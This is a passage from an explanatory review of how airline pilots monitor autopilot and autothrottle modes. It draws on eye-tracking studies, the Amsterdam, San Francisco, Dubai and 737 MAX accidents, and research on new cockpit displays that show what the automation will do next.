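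This explanation does not work for VNAV ALT, because the label was real and the aircraft later failed to descend. Many of the pilots were surprised and did not understand why. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the nine who had looked at the label either did not take in which VNAV submode it named or did not know what that submode would do. The second explanation is plausible because, according to a Boeing finding quoted by Rosenkrans, some pilots wrongly believed that every VNAV mode takes its altitude targets from the flight plan. Such a pilot could read "VNAV ALT" correctly and still expect the aircraft to start descending on schedule.

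Pilots also seem to take in only part of a label. Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during flights on a desktop simulator and asked what the instruments had shown. According to Sarter, the pilots remembered altitude, airspeed, engine power and position quite accurately. They could say whether a mode was engaged but often not which one, and they did worst on the VNAV submodes. They had tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the indications they remembered. The short glances in the 747-400 study could therefore mean that pilots took in little, though a familiar label may just be quick to read.

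Mumaw's two explanations also overlap, because pilots use what they know to decide where to look. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) discusses a model by Wickens that predicts gaze from four factors: how conspicuous an indication is, how often it changes, how much effort it takes to look at, and how much it matters to the task. The annunciator is easy to look at, but it changes much less often than the airspeed. How much it matters at a given moment depends on whether the mode might have changed and what difference that would make, which a pilot has to know already. Mumaw and colleagues consider this factor the most important of the four, and the only one that training can improve.

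They also interviewed ten highly experienced pilots about difficult situations, such as a controller keeping the aircraft at cruising height beyond its planned descent point. When the descent began, a skilled pilot would expect VNAV ALT to change to VNAV SPD, in which the aircraft pitches to hold a speed, and then to VNAV PTH near the planned path. A pilot who expects these changes knows when to check the annunciator and what it should show. The seven pilots who never looked at VNAV ALT may not have known that entering a new cruise altitude could change the submode. If so, they failed to look because they lacked that knowledge, and a reminder to scan the display more often would not have supplied it.

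### Crews that relied on other signs

Rosenkrans describes safety organisations' standard advice on missed mode changes, which was that pilots should watch the annunciator and call out every change, following their airline's procedures. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006), in *Mode Monitoring and Call-Outs*, examined what crews did in practice. Twelve professional pilots flew an hour-long trip from Amsterdam to London in a moving simulator with Boeing 737 displays. At the end, the glideslope capture failed and they had to go around.

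The modes changed 418 times in 12 flights, or about 35 times per flight. Pilots commanded 247 of the changes, and the automation made the other 171. Sarter reports that pilots looked at the annunciator within 10 seconds of 47 percent of the changes and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13 percent. They never looked at it to check the remaining 40 percent.

The 40 percent is close to the average miss rate for one pilot, not the share of changes that both pilots missed. The pilot flying checked 56 percent of the changes, and the other pilot, whose job includes monitoring, checked 65 percent. If the two pilots' lapses were independent, about 15 percent of the changes would have been missed by both. If both tended to be busy at the same moments, that share would have been higher.

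Björklund and colleagues concluded that crews relied little on the annunciator and kept track of the automation in various other ways. This makes sense for many mode changes, because a pilot who has just pressed a button has a good idea of which mode comes next, and one who sees the aircraft levelling off at the right altitude can infer that capture has begun. Pilots in the 747-400 study likewise preferred instruments showing what the aircraft was doing over labels showing what the automation was set to do.

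Björklund and colleagues found that pilots did not check the mode label significantly more often when the automation changed the mode than when they had commanded the change themselves. This suggests that having commanded a change was not the main reason pilots skipped the label. Perhaps they also expected most of the automatic changes, since many happen in the same order on every flight. If so, they would have been most likely to miss the automatic changes they did not expect.

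The aircraft's current behaviour is also a poor guide to what it will do next. In the VNAV ALT event, a pilot who watched only the altitude and speed would have seen a normal cruise. The MD-88 likewise kept climbing normally after losing its altitude capture. In both cases the annunciator gave a clue well before the flight path did.

### The claim that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of changes

Writers on flight-deck automation often repeat that 30 to 40 percent of changes on the annunciator go undetected. Rosenkrans quotes the figure from a 2004 conference paper in which Daniel Boorman and Mumaw proposed a new autopilot and FMS interface for Boeing. They noted that the display briefly draws a green box around each new mode, and wrote that "Boeing research indicates that 30–40 percent of these changes go undetected."

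The passage does not name the research or say how many pilots took part, what they were flying, or how the researchers decided that a pilot had failed to detect a change. The 747-400 study is a possible source, because Mumaw worked on it and the team had finished collecting data by February 2000, but the passage does not mention it. The 40 percent that Björklund and colleagues reported cannot be the source, since they published it two years later.

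How Boeing measured detection matters because a researcher could call a change "undetected" either when pilots did not look at it or when they showed no sign of noticing it. Björklund and colleagues counted changes that pilots did not look at, but some of those pilots may have known the mode anyway, and pilots who do look at a label may not register it. In the 747-400 study, pilots did not look at the false labels in 40 to 50 percent of cases, but they showed no sign of noticing anything wrong in 59 cases out of 60.

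The figure is therefore best read as Boeing's own summary of unpublished or unspecified tests. It roughly matches what Björklund and colleagues found about gaze, so it is not implausible. But it cannot support a claim that airline crews are confused about the mode 30 to 40 percent of the time, because most mode changes are routine and a pilot who misses one may still correctly predict what the aircraft will do.

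### Whether "loss of awareness" explains anything

Sidney Dekker, one of Björklund's co-authors, had already argued that researchers were too quick to explain accidents by what was missing from pilots' minds. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), he and Erik Hollnagel objected that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. An investigator might say that a crew missed a mode change because they had lost awareness of the mode, when the only evidence of that loss is the missed change. No finding could prove such an explanation wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel also complained that people apply the terms to situations very different from those researchers first used them to describe.

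Dekker and Hollnagel used the example of a 1973 crash at Boston, in which an airliner struck a seawall short of the runway in poor visibility. The NTSB described how small discrepancies had built up during the approach while the first officer, who was flying, concentrated on his flight director and neglected altitude, heading and airspeed. Dekker and Hollnagel thought a later investigator would probably have blamed complacency or lost awareness, terms that were not yet in fashion in 1973. The NTSB's account was more useful because someone could check each part against the evidence.

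Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They cited many experiments that had measured all three concepts through behaviour, physiological signs and people's own reports. They also argued that situation awareness is distinct from performance, so poor awareness cannot be just another name for a bad outcome, and that experiments can disprove claims about it.

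The VNAV ALT event supports them on this point. The pilots who were later surprised flew the cruise without any problem. To test the point, a researcher could have stopped the simulator during the cruise and asked when the descent would begin. This would have revealed the false belief before it had any effect, and the researcher could then have checked whether the pilots who held it were the ones whose aircraft failed to descend.

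Dekker and Hollnagel have the better case when nobody measured awareness at the time, as is normal after an accident. Saying that the Strasbourg crew lost mode awareness does not settle whether the captain forgot to change the mode or chose vertical speed and dialled in the wrong number. The same criticism applies to "did not monitor properly," which leaves out what the crew looked at, what they should have looked at, and why they didn't. The 747-400 study is more informative than these labels because it recorded how many pilots looked, how many acted, and what they knew about the submodes.

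### What gaze data cannot show

Eye trackers have since become cheaper and easier to use, and airlines have taken an interest in them for training. Mumaw and Billman think they are useful but warn against relying on them alone. A pilot can look at a display while thinking about a holiday or working out a complicated radio instruction. People concentrating on one task can also miss something unexpected where they are looking. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), almost half of the viewers following part of the action in a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it.

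Pilots can also notice something without looking directly at it, in which case an eye tracker records no glance. They can pick up movement at the edge of their vision, such as a fast-changing altitude scale or the other pilot reaching for a control. A missing glance is still fairly good evidence that a pilot did not read a small text label, which is harder to make out from the corner of the eye.

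Gaze patterns are also hard to interpret as signs of skill. Mumaw and colleagues found that pilots in the same study could differ by a factor of two or more in how long they looked at an instrument. They also compared two studies in which more time on the attitude indicator was associated with opposite results. Among 20 Airbus A320 pilots flying an approach by hand, the four most accurate spent more time looking at it than the others. Among ten Boeing 737 pilots on an automatic approach that they should have abandoned, the five who wrongly continued spent more time looking at it than the other five. An instructor could not tell from this time alone whether a pilot was doing well. Mumaw and colleagues concluded that such findings are not yet enough to teach pilots where to look.

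Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze data with other evidence to find out where a pilot's monitoring broke down. They suggest that the right control action at the right time may be the "gold standard," since a pilot who changes VNAV ALT to VNAV PTH before the descent point has probably noticed the label and understood it. Even then, they would ask whether the pilot knew how the submode would affect the aircraft, because a pilot can take the right step out of habit. Researchers can also listen to what pilots say to each other, or briefly hide the displays and ask for the current values. But pilots who expect questions may start watching the instruments to answer them, and pilots questioned only after the flight may have forgotten what they knew at the time.

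## Accidents from 2009 to 2019 and what the pilots had been told

Three Boeing airliners crashed between 2009 and 2016 with their engines at idle while the crews expected the autothrottle to supply thrust. Like the A320 at Bangalore in 1990, they lost speed close to the ground. The autothrottles worked as designed each time, but some of the rules they followed were missing from the pilots' manuals, and others were there but hard to piece together. In 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after repeated nose-down commands from an automatic function that the pilots' manual did not mention.

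### Amsterdam, 2009

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul stalled on approach to Amsterdam Schiphol and crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The first officer was flying. He had flown about 4,000 hours in the Turkish Air Force but was still learning the airline's routes, so the captain was also his instructor, and a third pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

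The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport* (2010) traces the loss of thrust to one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing the reflection of a radio signal. The right autopilot, which the first officer was using, took its height from the right altimeter, which was working. The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter, whichever pilot was flying, and would switch to the right one only if the left marked its data as unusable. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and marked it as normal. The altimeter reads between −2 and −6 feet when the aircraft is standing on the runway, so −8 was impossible, but it was within the range the system accepted.

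Just before a normal touchdown, the autothrottle pulls the thrust levers back to idle while the nose rises. Boeing calls this retard flare mode, and the annunciator shows it as RETARD. The mode engages only when four conditions hold:

- the radio height is below 27 feet
- the flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees
- the autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed
- the autopilot is not holding or capturing a selected altitude

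The false height satisfied the first condition while the aircraft was still at 2,000 feet. The autothrottle was already controlling speed, and the crew met the flap condition when they selected flaps 15. After that, only altitude hold kept the autothrottle from moving the thrust levers to idle. The crew had to leave altitude hold to descend, and the levers moved to idle when they selected vertical speed mode.

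The right autopilot had the correct height, so it continued the approach. It flew the descent the crew had selected, then captured and followed the glideslope. Meanwhile, the autothrottle was holding the engines at idle, as it would for landing. With the flaps out and so little thrust, the aircraft slowed down, and the autopilot kept raising the nose to make up for the lost lift.

| Local time | Height | Speed | Event |
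|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 ft | 175 kt | Aircraft begins to follow the localizer |
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft | 168 kt | Crew select vertical speed; RETARD appears and thrust goes to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 ft | 169 kt | Autopilot captures the glideslope |
| 10:25:10 | 900 ft | 158 kt | Crew select flaps 40 |
| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | 144 kt | Speed begins to fall below the selected value |
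| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | About 109 kt | Control columns shake to warn of a stall |

For most of this time, the crew would have expected idle thrust. The controller had turned them onto the localizer only 5.5 nautical miles (10 km) from the runway, where their altitude of 2,000 feet put them above the glideslope. They had to descend steeply and slow down, and the aircraft did both. The Dutch Safety Board calculates that the automation appeared to be working correctly for about 75 seconds after the descent began. To catch the problem then, the pilots would have had to notice that the engines had not powered up again. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator had trouble with a similar cue when the glideslope symbols vanished.

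Over the next 25 seconds, the signs became more obvious as the nose rose to about 10 degrees and, at 126 knots, the box around the speed reading turned amber and began to flash. The pilots were going through the landing checklist, which they had started late, and the third pilot was telling the cabin crew to sit down. During the checklist the captain called out "500 feet". According to the Board, the speed reading, level with the altitude reading on the other side of the same display, was then about 125 knots, 19 below the selected speed.

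Retard flare mode also interfered with the recovery. The first officer pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward as soon as the control column shook to warn of a stall. The captain then took control, the first officer probably let go, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle within about a second. In this mode a pilot can push the levers forward, but they return to idle when the pilot stops pushing, unless somebody disconnects the autothrottle. One of the pilots disconnected it three seconds after the warning, but the levers stayed at idle for another six seconds. By the time the captain selected full thrust, the aircraft had stalled and was about 350 feet above the ground, and recovering from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet. Simulator tests showed that full thrust immediately after the warning would have saved the aircraft.

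Most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study had also overlooked the autothrottle when they explained how to abandon a takeoff. The Amsterdam crew's printed Boeing procedure for an approaching stall did not include disconnecting the autothrottle first. The captain had last practised that recovery when he qualified on the 737, about 13 years earlier, because the rules did not require airlines to repeat the training.

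### The missing link between altimeter and autothrottle

The autothrottle responded the way its specification required to a height marked as normal, but aircraft of this type did not all share one specification. The Dutch Safety Board tested eight certified versions of the software, four from each of two suppliers, and found that they did not all respond alike to a false height. A version fitted to new aircraft from 2006 compared the two altimeters and allowed retard flare mode only if their readings were within 20 feet of each other. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use this version, and even it did not always prevent the problem. Software from Rockwell Collins, one of the suppliers, would also act on heights that the altimeter had marked as unusable, which the software's designers had not intended.

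Turkish Airlines flew aircraft with both suppliers' equipment, so even a pilot who had obtained the specification would have needed to know which software was on the aircraft. With the Rockwell Collins versions, a pilot relying on the intended logic would have reached the wrong conclusion.

Neither the flight manual nor the checklists explained that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter. According to the documentation, selecting the right-hand autopilot and flight director put the right-hand flight control computer in charge, using height data from the right altimeter. A crew could reasonably conclude from this that a faulty left altimeter did not matter while the first officer was flying. The training did not correct this impression because it did not fully cover the connections between the systems.

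The only relevant warning was in a guide that crews and mechanics consult when equipment is broken before departure. Under the guide, they were not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for approach and landing if a radio altimeter was not working. Boeing had added this warning in 2004 after a question from an airline. The Turkish crew had no reason to consult the guide because there was no record of a fault before the flight.

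After the accident, the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing to consider applying the warning to failures in flight. Boeing replied that a checklist needs a failure that pilots can readily identify, and no alert identified this one. It added that the correct response could differ between aircraft in the same fleet. These are fair objections to a checklist, but they do not explain why Boeing did not tell pilots about the connection in some other way. The Board thought that Boeing should have sent them a bulletin in 2004, and Boeing could not say why it had not.

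The crew had evidence that the altimeter was wrong. The landing gear warning sounded several times, once while the aircraft was above 8,000 feet, and the captain's display showed −8 feet. The left autopilot would not engage alongside the right one. The captain's flight director bars disappeared, as they normally do just before landing, and an amber light warned against using the automatic speed brakes while a green light showed that they were ready. The captain remarked "radio altimeter" during the descent, and the third pilot mentioned the failure again within half a minute after the thrust went to idle. By then RETARD was on both pilots' displays, but the pilots lacked the rule connecting it to the altimeter failure.

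Turkish Airlines required crews to call out changes on the annunciator, but its 737 pilots disagreed on how to apply this. Some called out the changes, while others only checked them silently, as Boeing's manual allowed. The cockpit recording contains no callout of the change to RETARD.

Boeing had known for years that this could happen. In June 2004 its Safety Review Board considered two cases in which retard flare mode had engaged at 2,100 and 1,200 feet because of negative altimeter readings. After simulator tests and a statistical analysis, Boeing decided that this was not a safety problem, because such a failure was unlikely below 500 feet and pilots had enough warnings to step in. The second reason depended on pilots monitoring well, although Mumaw had presented work for Boeing four years earlier on why monitoring fails.

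The reports that reached Boeing also made the problem look rarer than it was. Flight data from the accident aircraft contained 148 false altimeter heights in 1,143 flights. Retard flare mode had engaged too early on two of the last nine flights before the accident, but the crews had landed safely. They did not report it because they could not reproduce the fault on the ground or it did not recur on the way home. Woods and Sarter had warned that successful recoveries can hide a weakness. The Dutch Safety Board questioned calculating the rate of such failures over total flying hours, since this one could do harm only during an approach.

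Still, the missing information explains only part of the accident. Even without knowing about the altimeter, a pilot could see that idle thrust and a falling speed were wrong at 700 feet. Under the airline's rules, the captain should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, because the thrust was at idle and the checklist was unfinished. The Board attributed the stall to poor monitoring and a badly executed recovery as well as to the altimeter. But a crew that knew the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter would have had a reason to watch the thrust, or to disconnect the autothrottle, as soon as they saw −8 feet.

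### San Francisco, 2013

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured. No sensor had failed, and the crew were flying a visual approach with an instructor in the right-hand seat and a third pilot observing.

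The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected flight level change, a mode in which the autopilot adjusts pitch to hold speed while flying to the altitude set on the panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so it began to climb. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces the NTSB's account of what happened next, and NTSB slides describe what happened with the flight directors.

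| Pilots' action | Effect on the automation |
|---|---|
| Select flight level change below the panel altitude | Autopilot and autothrottle begin a climb |
| Disconnect the autopilot and pull the thrust levers to idle | Autothrottle changes to HOLD |
| Push the nose down | Descent steepens, with thrust still at idle |
| Switch off one flight director but leave the other on | Autothrottle remains in HOLD |
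| Raise the nose to stay on the path to the runway | Speed falls, and the autothrottle adds no thrust |

In HOLD, the motors that move the thrust levers are disengaged, and the thrust depends on where the pilot leaves the levers. Roger Cox, who led the flight operations group in the NTSB investigation, explains that Boeing added the mode to give pilots more control. On older models, pilots had to disconnect the autothrottle to adjust the thrust briefly. The 777's autothrottle detects that the pilot has moved the levers and stops moving them itself.

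This is convenient if the pilot knows it has happened. But the autothrottle can also "wake up" in some circumstances and add thrust when the aircraft gets too slow, and pilots could come to rely on this protection. AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, reported from the NTSB's meeting that Boeing had not designed this protection to work in HOLD with a flight director on. A pilot could therefore pull the levers back for a few seconds, expecting the automation to control the speed as usual, and unknowingly switch off the protection.

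The crew nearly restored automatic speed control by accident. The autothrottle returns to controlling speed if the autopilot and both flight directors are off. The pilot flying called for the flight director to be off, but the two flight directors were never off at the same time. At Bangalore 23 years earlier, the A320's autothrust had likewise stayed at idle because one flight director was still on. On both manufacturers' aircraft, the switch for displaying steering commands also affected whether the automation would maintain speed.

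At about 500 feet the 777 passed down through the normal 3-degree path to the runway, descending at 1,200 feet per minute with its engines at idle. Asiana's rules required a stable approach by then, and this one was not stable. None of the three pilots had noticed the change to HOLD. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, a trade-press account of the investigation, the pilot flying steadily pulled back on the column as the aircraft sank further below the path. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward about seven seconds before impact, as the column began to shake. By then the aircraft was at about 90 feet and 110 knots, according to the NTSB slides.

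According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated the automatic speed control, failed to monitor the speed and went around too late. The first contributing factor it listed was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. AOPA reports that the board also cited fatigue.

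Robert Sumwalt, a member of the board, said of the documentation, "If you piece it all together, you could understand this," but added that nobody had presented it clearly to the pilot. The pilots' books in the Amsterdam accident had omitted the connection between the altimeter and the autothrottle. A reader of the 777's documentation could in principle work out the answer by combining statements about flight level change, HOLD, the flight directors and the low-speed protection. The documentation might therefore have come close to passing Degani and Heymann's test for sufficient information and still have left an ordinary reader with the wrong expectation.

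Some pilots habitually switched both flight directors off and then turned one back on, which would have reset the autothrottle. The NTSB's slides describe this as an informal practice that pilots used on circling approaches but not on visual ones. Neither the 777's operating manual nor its training manual mentioned the reset, so pilots could have learned the routine without knowing that it also restored the speed protection.

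The annunciator showed the change to HOLD, but that label did not indicate that the low-speed protection was unavailable. The 737-300 has a similarly labeled mode, THR HOLD, which is harmless during takeoff because the thrust levers are already at takeoff thrust, but the levers on the 777 at San Francisco were at idle.

According to AIN (2014), Asiana argued that the autothrottle was inadequate and that the low-speed alert came too late for a crew near the ground with the engines at idle. It wanted Boeing to change the alert. Boeing answered that the pilots had "numerous cues" that they could see or feel. Boeing was right that the crew had enough information to detect the falling speed, and the NTSB blamed them for missing it. But this does not answer the complaint about the documentation. The manuals had not made clear when the autothrottle would not maintain the speed, and a pilot who believes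 it is doing so has less reason to check the speed.

Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, connected these failures, saying the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014).

### Earlier warnings about HOLD

In 2010, three years before the accident, an FAA test pilot discovered the same behaviour in a Boeing 787, whose autothrottle logic was essentially the same as the 777's. The speed began to fall in flight level change mode with the autothrottle in HOLD. He let it keep falling to see whether the autothrottle would add thrust, as he expected. It did not, and he eventually added the thrust himself.

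This pilot had 500 hours on the 777 and tested aircraft for the regulator. His surprise makes it hard to explain the Asiana pilot's misunderstanding only by inexperience or one airline's training, though a single case does not show how many other 777 pilots shared it. The test pilot discovered his mistake while he still had height and attention to spare, but the Asiana crew discovered theirs only seconds before the aircraft hit the seawall.

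He raised his concern with the FAA's certification officials. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commented on the same feature after six validation flights in a 787 in May 2011. It accepted that the rules did not require an autothrottle to activate automatically at low speed. But it said pilots might see an "inconsistency" in a protection that was available in some modes but not others. According to Javaux's theory, pilots would tend to assume the protection was always there.

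Boeing responded by adding clearer guidance to the 787's manual but did not change the logic. In 2014 the NTSB still found the 777's documentation inadequate. The officials had treated the problem as one of explanation, which could have been reasonable if the pilots of the older aircraft had also received the explanation.

### Dubai, 2016

The third accident involved a switch that does nothing in one situation. On 3 August 2016, an Emirates Boeing 777-300 from Trivandrum in India floated a long way down the runway at Dubai before its wheels touched. The crew decided to go around. The aircraft lifted off, climbed to about 85 feet, sank back and slid along the runway on its belly. SKYbrary's *B773, Dubai UAE, 2016* records that all 300 people on board escaped, four of the cabin crew with serious injuries. A firefighter died when a panel from the burning aircraft fell on him, according to the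 Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

To go around in the air, a pilot presses a go-around switch and the autothrottle advances the thrust levers. The pilots raise the nose, partly retract the flaps and bring up the landing gear. According to FlightGlobal's account of the preliminary investigation, the 777's go-around switches stop working once the landing gear touches the runway, and the pilots have to push the thrust levers forward by hand. This presumably prevents an accidental press from sending a braking aircraft back to high thrust. At Nagoya, a crew got into trouble because the first officer touched the go lever by mistake.

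The Dubai crew followed the routine for a go-around begun in the air. The aircraft became airborne four seconds after an automatic warning about the long landing. The flaps began to retract about four seconds later, and a pilot moved the landing gear lever two seconds after that. Everything happened as it should except that the engines stayed at idle. The aircraft still had enough speed to leave the ground, helped by a headwind, so the climb would have looked normal at first.

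*Final Report B773 Dubai UAE Runway Impact Attempted GA, 3 Aug 2016* (2020), from the United Arab Emirates' aviation authority (GCAA), found that neither pilot noticed that the autothrottle had not responded to the switch. Both eventually saw the speed falling. The thrust levers stayed at idle until three seconds before impact. AeroInside's *Emirates B773 at Dubai on Aug 3rd 2016* lists this first among the investigators' causes and the crew's failure to scan the main flight instruments second.

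Aerossurance's *Emirates B777 A6-EMW* reports that each pilot had more than 7,000 flight hours, including over 1,000 on the 777. But the investigation found that they were unfamiliar with starting a go-around after touchdown and missed several required procedures that could have helped them recover. Practice at ordinary go-arounds could have made the mistake more likely. A pilot who always starts them in the air sees thrust increase every time they press the switch and, according to Javaux's theory, may forget that this doesn't happen after touchdown.

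The accident is not clear evidence for his theory, however. The pilots may never have learned about the inhibited switch. Or they may have known the rule but not realised that the wheels had touched, since the landing was long and the aircraft was on the runway only briefly. If so, a clearer manual would not have corrected their mistake.

The annunciator was of limited help for a related reason. The switch had no effect, so there was no new thrust mode to display. The pilots would have had to notice that the usual go-around label was missing while they were flying a few feet above the runway. Checking that the levers had moved would have been simpler and would have revealed the problem whatever the pilots believed about the switch. The investigators sent recommendations to Boeing and the FAA as well as to Emirates, the airport and the local authorities.

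### A function left out of the manual

Pilots in the first three accidents had names and labels for the modes involved, but Boeing 737 MAX pilots had neither for the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, the MCAS software automatically pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. It did this by tilting the stabiliser, the same surface that had overpowered the crew's elevator at Nagoya.

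A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. The Independent reports that authorities grounded the type worldwide within days of the second accident.

Indonesian investigators found that MCAS on the Lion Air aircraft had relied on a single sensor, which gave a false angle and caused MCAS to push the nose down. PBS reported that their statement called the design and certification of MCAS inadequate and said that "the aircraft flight manual and flight crew training did not include information about MCAS." The software was deterministic and Boeing's engineers had its rules, but airline pilots could not have misread those rules because Boeing had not given them to pilots.

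The Lion Air accident therefore differs in kind from the one at San Francisco. It shows what can happen when a manufacturer does not disclose how a system works, but not whether pilots would have understood the logic if they had seen it. The Ethiopian accident is a less clear test because MCAS was public knowledge by then. Both MCAS accidents led to changes in US law and certification rules.

The Amsterdam accident falls between these cases. As in the Lion Air accident, an automatic system acted on one faulty sensor, and the manuals did not mention that the system depended on it. But the Lion Air pilots had not been told even the name of the function that was moving the stabiliser, while the Turkish pilots could read RETARD on their displays and had been trained for the ordinary landing in which that label appears. They knew what the mode did but could not have known from their manuals why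 it might engage at 2,000 feet.

The Lion Air accident, too, had causes other than missing disclosure. The Phnom Penh Post reports that the sensor was miscalibrated, the airline's maintenance crews had not caught this, and the previous flight had also had control problems. The accident crew had to deal with several alerts, repeated MCAS commands and frequent calls from air traffic control. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the investigators found weaknesses in the pilots' manual flying, use of checklists and communication, and instructors had already seen some of these weaknesses in training.

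A page about MCAS in the manual would have given the pilots a possible explanation for what the aircraft was doing. They would still have had to remember it and connect it to the false readings while struggling to keep the nose up, and the Asiana and Emirates accidents give some reason to doubt that a page alone would have been enough. But without it, even a crew that knew everything Boeing had told them would have had to work out what MCAS was doing from the aircraft's movements.

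## New displays, rules and training, 1996 to 2026

By the time the two 737 MAXs crashed, researchers had been designing alternatives to the mode annunciator for more than 20 years. Some designed displays that showed the path the aircraft was about to follow. Others gave pilots a different way to select modes or tried to simplify the mode logic. Meanwhile, airlines and regulators tried to prevent the same surprises through training and certification.

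### Drawing the path ahead

In the mid-1990s the navigation display showed pilots the planned route from above, but they had no similar view of a climb or descent, where the automation confused them most. Vakil (1996), in *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, proposed adding a side view of the flight below the map. A magenta line showed the programmed path, and a green line showed where the aircraft would go if nobody changed the settings. The display also named the current mode and the modes that would follow.

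Eight pilots who flew highly automated airliners watched simulated flights lasting about five minutes each, with a researcher at the controls. They pressed a button and explained what was wrong whenever they noticed an unexpected mode change, a mistaken entry or anything unsafe. Each pilot saw seven kinds of problem twice, once with the side view and once without it. The two cases took place in different airspace so that the second was hard to recognise. Nothing went wrong in a third of the flights. The pilots also had to keep a moving bar centred with a control stick, so that they would not have more time to watch the displays than a real crew does.

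| Trouble | Average effect of the side view | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Climb too steep for the aircraft to keep its speed | Reported 60.6 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Descent too steep to stay within the speed limit | Reported 40.3 seconds sooner | 95% |
| Glideslope transmitter fails | Reported 17.2 seconds sooner | 80% |
| Tailwind pushes the aircraft off its VNAV path | Reported 4.7 seconds sooner | Not significant |
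| Aircraft climbs after the flaps come down too early | Reported 0.8 seconds later | Not significant |
| Autopilot fails to capture the selected altitude | 45.8 feet less deviation | Not significant |
| Pilot flying dials in the wrong altitude | 117.1 feet more deviation | Not significant |

The side view helped most when pilots would otherwise have had to do mental arithmetic. In the first two cases, air traffic control asked for a climb or descent that the aircraft could not fly at a safe speed. The green line showed this well before the automatic speed protection took over, and some pilots could also say how far past the waypoint they would reach the required altitude. In another case, the pilot flying selected vertical speed just before the aircraft levelled off, and the aircraft flew through the selected altitude, much as the MD-88 had. The ordinary altitude scale already showed that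 problem, and the pilots tended to watch it.

The side view could also help pilots explain a surprise they had noticed by other means. When the early flaps made the aircraft climb, pilots reacted first to the rising nose, then saw on the side view that the aircraft was heading for the altitude set in case the landing was abandoned. Across all the cases, pilots gave better explanations with the display, at a confidence level of 90 percent.

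Vakil's experiment is direct evidence that a display can help pilots detect and understand mode problems, but its eight participants were volunteers who knew they were looking for problems. Vakil had also given the simulated autopilot few rules so that he could explain them quickly. On an aircraft with hundreds of rules, pilots would need a prediction more, but it would be harder for engineers to calculate.

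Airliners did get vertical displays, but without the predicted modes. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues write in *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State* that Boeing offered a vertical display as an option on the 737 in 2003, and that one is now an option on the 777, the 787 and the Airbus A350. The display shows the planned path and a line extending at the aircraft's current angle of climb or descent.

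That line can mislead a pilot whose aircraft is slowing down. Suppose the FMS has planned a descent at 290 knots, slowing to 250 just before a waypoint that the aircraft must cross at 11,000 feet. At the start of the descent, a controller asks the crew to slow to 250 immediately. The aircraft descends gently while it loses speed, so it ends up above the planned path, and the line indicates that it will cross the waypoint too high. But once it reaches 250 knots, it can descend more steeply than planned, and rejoins the path at the waypoint.

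Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center added a green line showing the next five minutes of flight, with a circle and a label wherever the mode would change. Ten airline crews tried it in a moving simulator. When the aircraft was off the planned path, all the pilots flying without the green line extended the speed brakes, panels that increase drag, to get back to it. With the line, they could see that the aircraft would meet the upcoming restriction without the brakes. Leaving the brakes alone saved 500 pounds (230 kg) of fuel.

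The pilots rated the display's acceptability at just over 6 out of 7. The published results consist only of such ratings and the fuel saving, and the trial included no special failures to test the prediction. Etherington and colleagues also found that many pilots forgot about the display when busy and went back to using the speed brakes. They thought more training and daily use would cure this. If it did not, the display would be least useful during hectic descents, when pilots most need to know what comes next.

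### Showing what the automation controls

A pilot may also want the answer to a simpler question, such as whether anything is holding the airspeed. Li, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot’s Monitoring Performance*, list the steps this takes on a Boeing 777:

1. Read the autothrottle label.
2. Remember whether that mode controls speed, since HOLD and THR do not.
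3. If the label is anything other than SPD, read the pitch label.
4. Remember whether that pitch mode controls speed.
5. If it does, check that the autopilot is engaged.

Their alternative was to put a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading on the main flight display when the corresponding mode was active. Pilots look at these values far more often than at the annunciator, so they would see the border without having to look for it.

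Twenty participants with 40 to 11,000 hours of flying experience watched recordings of an approach to London Gatwick with and without the borders. The modes changed in ways participants were unlikely to expect. With the borders, participants looked at the display more often but more briefly, and reported lower mental demand. Li and colleagues conclude that pilots could identify the modes more quickly and accurately.

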